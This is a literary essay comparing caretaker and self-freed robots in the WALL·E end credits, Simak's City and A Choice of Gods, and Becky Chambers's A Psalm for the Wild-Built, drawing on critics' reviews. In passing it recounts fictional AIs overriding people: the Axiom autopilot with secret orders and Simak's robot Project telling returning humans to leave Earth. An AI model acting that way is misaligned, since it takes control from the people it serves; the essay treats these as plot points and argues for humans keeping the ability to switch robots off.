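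The people who made the credits had thought about his worry. In Art of the Title's *WALL·E*, the sequence's director, Jim Capobianco, says its main purpose was "to finish the story" and show that the humans would survive. The animator Alexander Woo adds that they didn't want the new civilisation to repeat the old one's destructive path, so they stopped somewhere before the industrial revolution. This is not entirely reassuring, because Woo thinks the last thing they showed was the discovery of electricity, and the pictures run from cave painting to imitations of Turner, Seurat and Van Gogh, who all painted in an industrial age. A society that already owns intelligent robots also can't really stop short of industry.

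Westfahl also wonders whether the film-makers sketched these scenes, instead of fully animating them, because they didn't quite believe in them. Capobianco's account makes this unlikely, because Stanton had asked for something like a big art history book. Flat drawings also go well with lettering and probably cost less.

The better case for partnership is in the pictures themselves. On the Axiom, robots did everything while the passengers lay in floating chairs. In most of the scenes Westfahl lists, a person is working too, and nobody is in a chair. These people have only just learned to stand, and their captain thinks pizza grows on plants, so without help they might well starve. MediaCommons' *WALL-E and Utopia* reads the sequence this way, as humans relearning civilisation alongside WALL-E and EVE without repeating their mistakes. The sequence ends with a tree whose roots reach down to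 the old boot.

Westfahl is right that people could become dependent on the robots' help again, and nothing in the credits would prevent it. But the Axiom's passengers lost control of their lives under an autopilot with secret orders, and the robots in the credits have no such orders that we know of. The danger he describes is a reason for people to keep the ability to switch the robots off rather than to send WALL-E away.

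### The influences Stanton names

In the interview that Disney supplied to Movie Mom, Stanton calls *WALL-E* a love letter to the films that affected him between 1968 and 1982, including *Silent Running*, *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, *2001* and *Star Wars*. He wanted a robot that spoke like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, and Ben Burtt, who had created R2-D2's sounds, supplied WALL-E's voice. Stanton told Creative Loafing that the team watched Buster Keaton and Charlie Chaplin to learn how to do without dialogue. In the film's production notes, he compares the robot to Robinson Crusoe.

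Stanton doesn't mention Simak in any of these accounts. That alone proves little, because he was mostly listing films and could easily have forgotten a novel from childhood. But one film on his list, *Silent Running* (1972), already has a caretaker robot. In it, a man and some small drones tend the last of Earth's forests on a spaceship, and at the end a single drone is left alone with the trees and a watering can. Stanton could have got the idea of a lonely robot looking after living things from that film without reading *City*.

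Other critics trace the film's ancestry without mentioning Simak. Booker compares WALL-E with R2-D2 and with Number 5, the robot in *Short Circuit* (1986), and AUTO with HAL. He also mentions *Pinocchio 3000* and *City of Ember*, a 2008 film about people living underground, but not Simak's *City*. Typeset in the Future adds *Brazil* and *The Terminator*. A review from Seattle Pacific University goes further back, to Noah's Ark and Jonathan Swift.

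Most of these comparisons are with other films, but Westfahl also draws on written science fiction. He cites David H. Keller's 1928 story "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" in connection with the immobile passengers. His use of written sources probably explains why he thought of *City* and the others didn't. The exception is the SF Encyclopedia's entry on *WALL-E*, which also draws on written science fiction. It links the film to stories about generation starships, human decline and Asimov's laws of robotics, but does not mention Jenkins, whom the same encyclopedia praises in its entry on Simak.

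## Robots that stop serving in A Psalm for the Wild-Built

Westfahl would have liked the robots of *WALL-E* to fly away and let people manage by themselves. In Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), the robots left their factories by choice about two hundred years before the story starts, and people have managed without them. The book fits the definition of a caretaker robot poorly, because people still live on Panga, where the story takes place, and the robots look after nobody.

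Panga isn't Earth either. The synopsis on Worlds Without End's page for *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* refers to "the robots of Earth", but the extract below it calls Panga a moon. Chambers described the book as a "mellow solarpunk journey on an imagined moon" in a blog post quoted in Dan Friedman's *Tea And 'A Psalm for the Wild-Built' On The Moon*, published by Book and Film Globe. Solarpunk is recent fiction about societies that live within ecological limits.

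Like Jenkins, Chambers's robots began as machines built to work for people, but unlike him, they chose to stop serving.

### The Parting Promise

The novella opens with a passage by Brother Gil, a monk who writes about the Factory Age. Manufacturers first used robots to help human workers and later to replace them. Eventually factories ran all twenty hours of the Pangan day with nobody inside, while people were desperate for jobs. Then the robots became conscious, and no one has found out why. People offered them citizenship, but the robots' chosen speaker, Floor-AB #921, politely declined, saying that robots had known only "a life of human design" and wanted to observe the wilderness, which has no design.

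WNYC's *A Monk And A Robot Meet In A Forest* describes the robots as going on strike, which is a little off, since strikers usually mean to return once they get what they want, and these robots wanted only to leave. Gautam Bhatia's review in Strange Horizons explains the agreement they left under, the Parting Promise. Robots may return if and how they choose, but humans may not make contact first. People also kept only half of Panga's single continent, left the other half to nature, and barely touch the ocean.

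*City* has no such treaty, and Jenkins removes the humans himself. Both books open with a debate about the past, a similarity that none of the reviewers discussed below mentions. Simak's dog scholars argue over whether humans ever existed, and Chambers's monks argue over which of their six gods woke the robots. The robots on Panga still live in the woods, though, and could settle at least some of the monks' argument if the Promise let anyone ask them.

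### New robots from old parts

Panga's robots could outlast even Jenkins if they kept repairing themselves, but they decided against it. Lyz Peel explains in a 2026 essay for Strange Horizons that they instead build new robots from the working parts of dead ones. They went into the wilderness to study nature, and they think living forever would contradict it. There will be no more robots once the last usable parts wear out.

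Splendid Speckled Mosscap, the robot in the story, is one of these "wild-built" machines. It has never worked in a factory, although its central compartment still has a textile company's stamp on it. Old parts carry what the robots call remnants, which are somewhere between memories and instincts. Mosscap has a remnant of chairs but has never sat in one, and a ruined factory fills it with a dread it can't explain.

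Mosscap has therefore inherited some feelings about the past but knows very little about people. Jenkins, by contrast, remembers humans well, and this gives him a power over the dogs that Mosscap could never have over anyone on Panga.

### What Mosscap wants to know

Sibling Dex, a human monk, travels from village to village serving tea and listening to people's troubles. Dex is good at the work but unhappy, and sets out through the protected wilderness for a ruined hermitage where crickets may still sing. On the way, Dex meets the robot Mosscap, which walks out of the forest. Mosscap has volunteered to find out how people have been doing since the robots left, and its question is "What do humans need?"

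According to SuperSummary's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, Dex thinks nobody could answer this because needs differ from person to person and moment to moment. They do, which is a good reason to ask people instead of guessing. Jenkins guessed what Jerome Webster and the dogs needed, whereas Mosscap starts by assuming that it doesn't know.

Mosscap has an easier job than Jenkins, who had to deal with the ants. Nobody on Panga is in danger, so Mosscap can wander and collect answers for as long as it likes.

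### Whether Dex needs a purpose

Dex and Mosscap talk about purpose in a cave where they shelter from the rain, and again at the hermitage. Dex has useful work and a comfortable life and can't understand why these aren't enough. Dex's religion teaches that people choose their own purposes and can change them, according to a passage that a reader copied into the online notes *A psalm for the wild built*. The gods don't assign them. Dex has already changed purpose once, from tending a monastery garden to serving tea, but the unhappiness came back.

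Mosscap answers that Dex is an animal and that animals have no purpose, because nothing does. It says that doing things that matter to other people is fine, and that it likes doing them too. But if it preferred to spend the rest of its days in a cave watching stalagmites with a robot called Frostfrog, that would be equally good. Mosscap tells Dex that it is enough to exist and marvel at the world, and that Dex doesn't have to earn that right.

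Mosscap also appeals to the robots' history. In a line quoted on Dustbunny Archives' *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, it calls "our refusal of your purpose" the crowning mark of robots' intellectual maturity and asks why Dex wants the opposite. Dex maintains that looking for a purpose is part of being human, but Mosscap wonders whether somebody taught humans to look for one. When Dex asks how it can be comfortable with the idea of being meaningless, Mosscap replies that it knows it is wonderful no matter what.

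Mosscap's appeal to the robots' history is its weaker argument. The robots refused a purpose that manufacturers had forced on them, whereas Dex chose to serve tea. Their refusal doesn't show that anyone can do without a purpose of their own, and the robots arguably found one in observing the wilderness. Mosscap is more convincing when it says that Dex need not earn the right to exist. But a person can accept this and still want to do something worthwhile, and accepting it doesn't tell Dex what to do next. At the end of the book, Dex has agreed to take Mosscap around Panga but still doesn't know what to do beyond that.

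In *Feeling Solarpunk*, Kurt David (2023), a former schoolteacher and union activist, wanted to believe Mosscap but couldn't quite. He thinks its "just-live logic" may work on Panga but falls short in the present, where things improve only if people struggle for them. This is a fair limit on Mosscap's advice, since everyone on Panga has food and shelter, and Mosscap, which runs on sunlight, needs neither.

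### Tea, stew and a towel

Jenkins would have found Mosscap's advice hard to accept. He finds his worth in service, but by Mosscap's reasoning he would have been worth just as much if he had never served anyone.

Yet Mosscap does many things a butler might do. It catches Dex during a fall from a ledge and lights up the cave with its fingertips. At the hermitage, according to SuperSummary, it consults the library on how to build a fire and make tea, then brews a cup from wild thyme, the only plant it is sure Dex can safely swallow. Although the tea is bitter, Dex sincerely calls it the best in years.

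This continues in the sequel, *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022). In its first chapter, reproduced on Macmillan's *The Highway*, Mosscap offers to cook a bean stew while Dex showers, and apparently hangs up the towel that Dex forgot. Dex is uncomfortable letting a robot do chores and tells it that it doesn't have to. "Of course I don't have to," Mosscap scoffs. Dex shares some of the unease about Jenkins's servile manners expressed in the SF Encyclopedia.

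Mosscap is free to refuse, unlike the Jenkins of "Huddling Place", who has a master. The contrast with the later Jenkins is less clear, since nobody makes him guide the dogs. He and Mosscap differ more clearly in how they would live without anyone to help. Mosscap can picture itself quite happy in Frostfrog's cave, while Jenkins, left with some mice, goes on keeping house.

Mosscap is less free of purpose than it sounds, though. Ten minutes before it reaches its first village, it panics that it might make a mess of meeting humans, which is "rather the whole point of me being here". Mosscap volunteered for this task, but the task can evidently worry it as much as an assigned one would. Dex tells it that it doesn't have to do anything except be itself, which is more or less what Mosscap told Dex at the hermitage.

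### Closer cases in Simak

Two groups of robots in Simak's fiction resemble Mosscap's people more than Jenkins does, but the resemblance is not evidence that Chambers read either book.

The wild robots of *City* live without masters and eventually leave for the stars. Like Panga's robots, they tend nobody. But Panga's robots chose to leave and wanted nothing more to do with human projects, while the wild robots were left behind by humans and carried on their makers' science and engineering. Both groups also send a robot back, Andrew to tell Jenkins about work that needs doing and Mosscap to ask whether there is any.

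The second group is in Simak's novel *A Choice of Gods* (1972), where most people vanish from Earth in 2135. Those who remain include the Whitney family and a group of Native Americans who want nothing to do with robots. They all live for thousands of years, and some learn to travel to the stars by thought. In the Simak Bibliography's entry on *A Choice of Gods*, Robert J. Ewald compares the Whitneys, who have lived in the same house for five thousand years, with the Websters.

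The disappearance in *A Choice of Gods* leaves a huge number of robots with nobody to work for. They fall into three groups (Science Fiction Ruminations, 2012). Some keep house for the Whitneys, some have formed a monastery, and others have built a far larger robot mind that they call the Project. The Goodreads synopsis lists only the robots who went on serving humans and those who founded a religious society.

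The monks make the most interesting comparison with Chambers's robots. They continue a human religion that the humans have mostly dropped, so in a sense they are caretakers of a faith. On Panga the monk, Dex, is human, and the robot, Mosscap, can't see the need for shrines. When Dex stops at one in the sequel, Mosscap asks why, given that the god won't notice. Panga's robots also didn't maintain the hermitage, as Jenkins surely would have, and it fell into ruin over two centuries in their half of the continent.

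Simak's robots also find it harder to stop serving. Their programming still makes them want to help people, and even the builders of the Project end up helping them. The vanished humans, who still have their machines and are still greedy, plan to come back and exploit the Earth. The Project has reached an intelligence at the centre of the galaxy, which regards humanity as "a transient factor" and no concern of its own. Through the Project, the robots tell the returning humans that the Earth is part of this intelligence's experiment and that they must leave it alone, which protects the Whitneys and their neighbours more than household service could.

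Science Fiction Ruminations objects that the Whitneys can give up technology only because a robot plants their crops. A commenter on the review goes further and calls this "a plantation owner's dream" of willing slaves. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Panga, because its people learned to live simply after their robots had gone. Dex, for example, travels by pedalling a heavy wagon. But Bhatia finds a smaller version of the same problem in the pocket computers that everyone on Panga owns, since Chambers doesn't explain how a society opposed to mining and waste makes them.

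### What reviewers compared it with

Bhatia reads Panga as a degrowth society, one that has deliberately stopped its economy from expanding, and he links this to the argument about purpose. In his reading, the robots have freed themselves from needing a goal, and Dex's discontent may be a remnant of an age that ran on conflict and growth. This would explain why a new job didn't help Dex, but as Bhatia admits, the book only hints at it. Brianna Best, in *Review of A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, similarly sees the robots' departure as a choice of "being rather than doing". Bhatia, Best and Peel don't mention Simak, though Peel compares the novella with books by Kim Stanley Robinson and Ursula K. Le Guin.

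Friedman calls the novella "in certain ways, a response to" Walter M. Miller Jr.'s *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), in which monks preserve scraps of knowledge after a nuclear war. "Response" implies influence, but he supports it only by pointing to similarities. Both books follow a monk who is uneasy in a world recovering from disaster, though Chambers's world is much kinder. Friedman also calls her book an eclogue, or pastoral dialogue. Critics often call Simak pastoral too, but Friedman means a conversation set in the countryside and doesn't discuss Simak.

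*A Psalm for the Wild-Built* reminded James Wallace Harris, writing in Classics of Science Fiction in November 2025, of L. Frank Baum's Oz books and the animated film *The Wild Robot* (2024). He says little about why, except that the film has a similar "vibe". In the film, a service robot washes up on an island without people, looks for someone to help and ends up raising an orphaned gosling. Harris doesn't mention Simak, but she is more like Jenkins, who looks after the dogs in Simak's *City*, than like Mosscap, which went into the woods to watch the animals.

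The one page that connects the two writers is SFcrowsnest's unsigned profile, *Clifford D. Simak*. It credits Simak with insisting that the cosmos might be "rural, kindly and strange all at once", and says that writers "from Zelazny to Becky Chambers" later took the same road. The phrase doesn't name any of Chambers's books or show that she had read Simak. It is also very broad, since Roger Zelazny is best known for novels about warring gods and princes. The profile says Simak's robots have "the souls of butlers", but it doesn't compare them with Chambers's robots.
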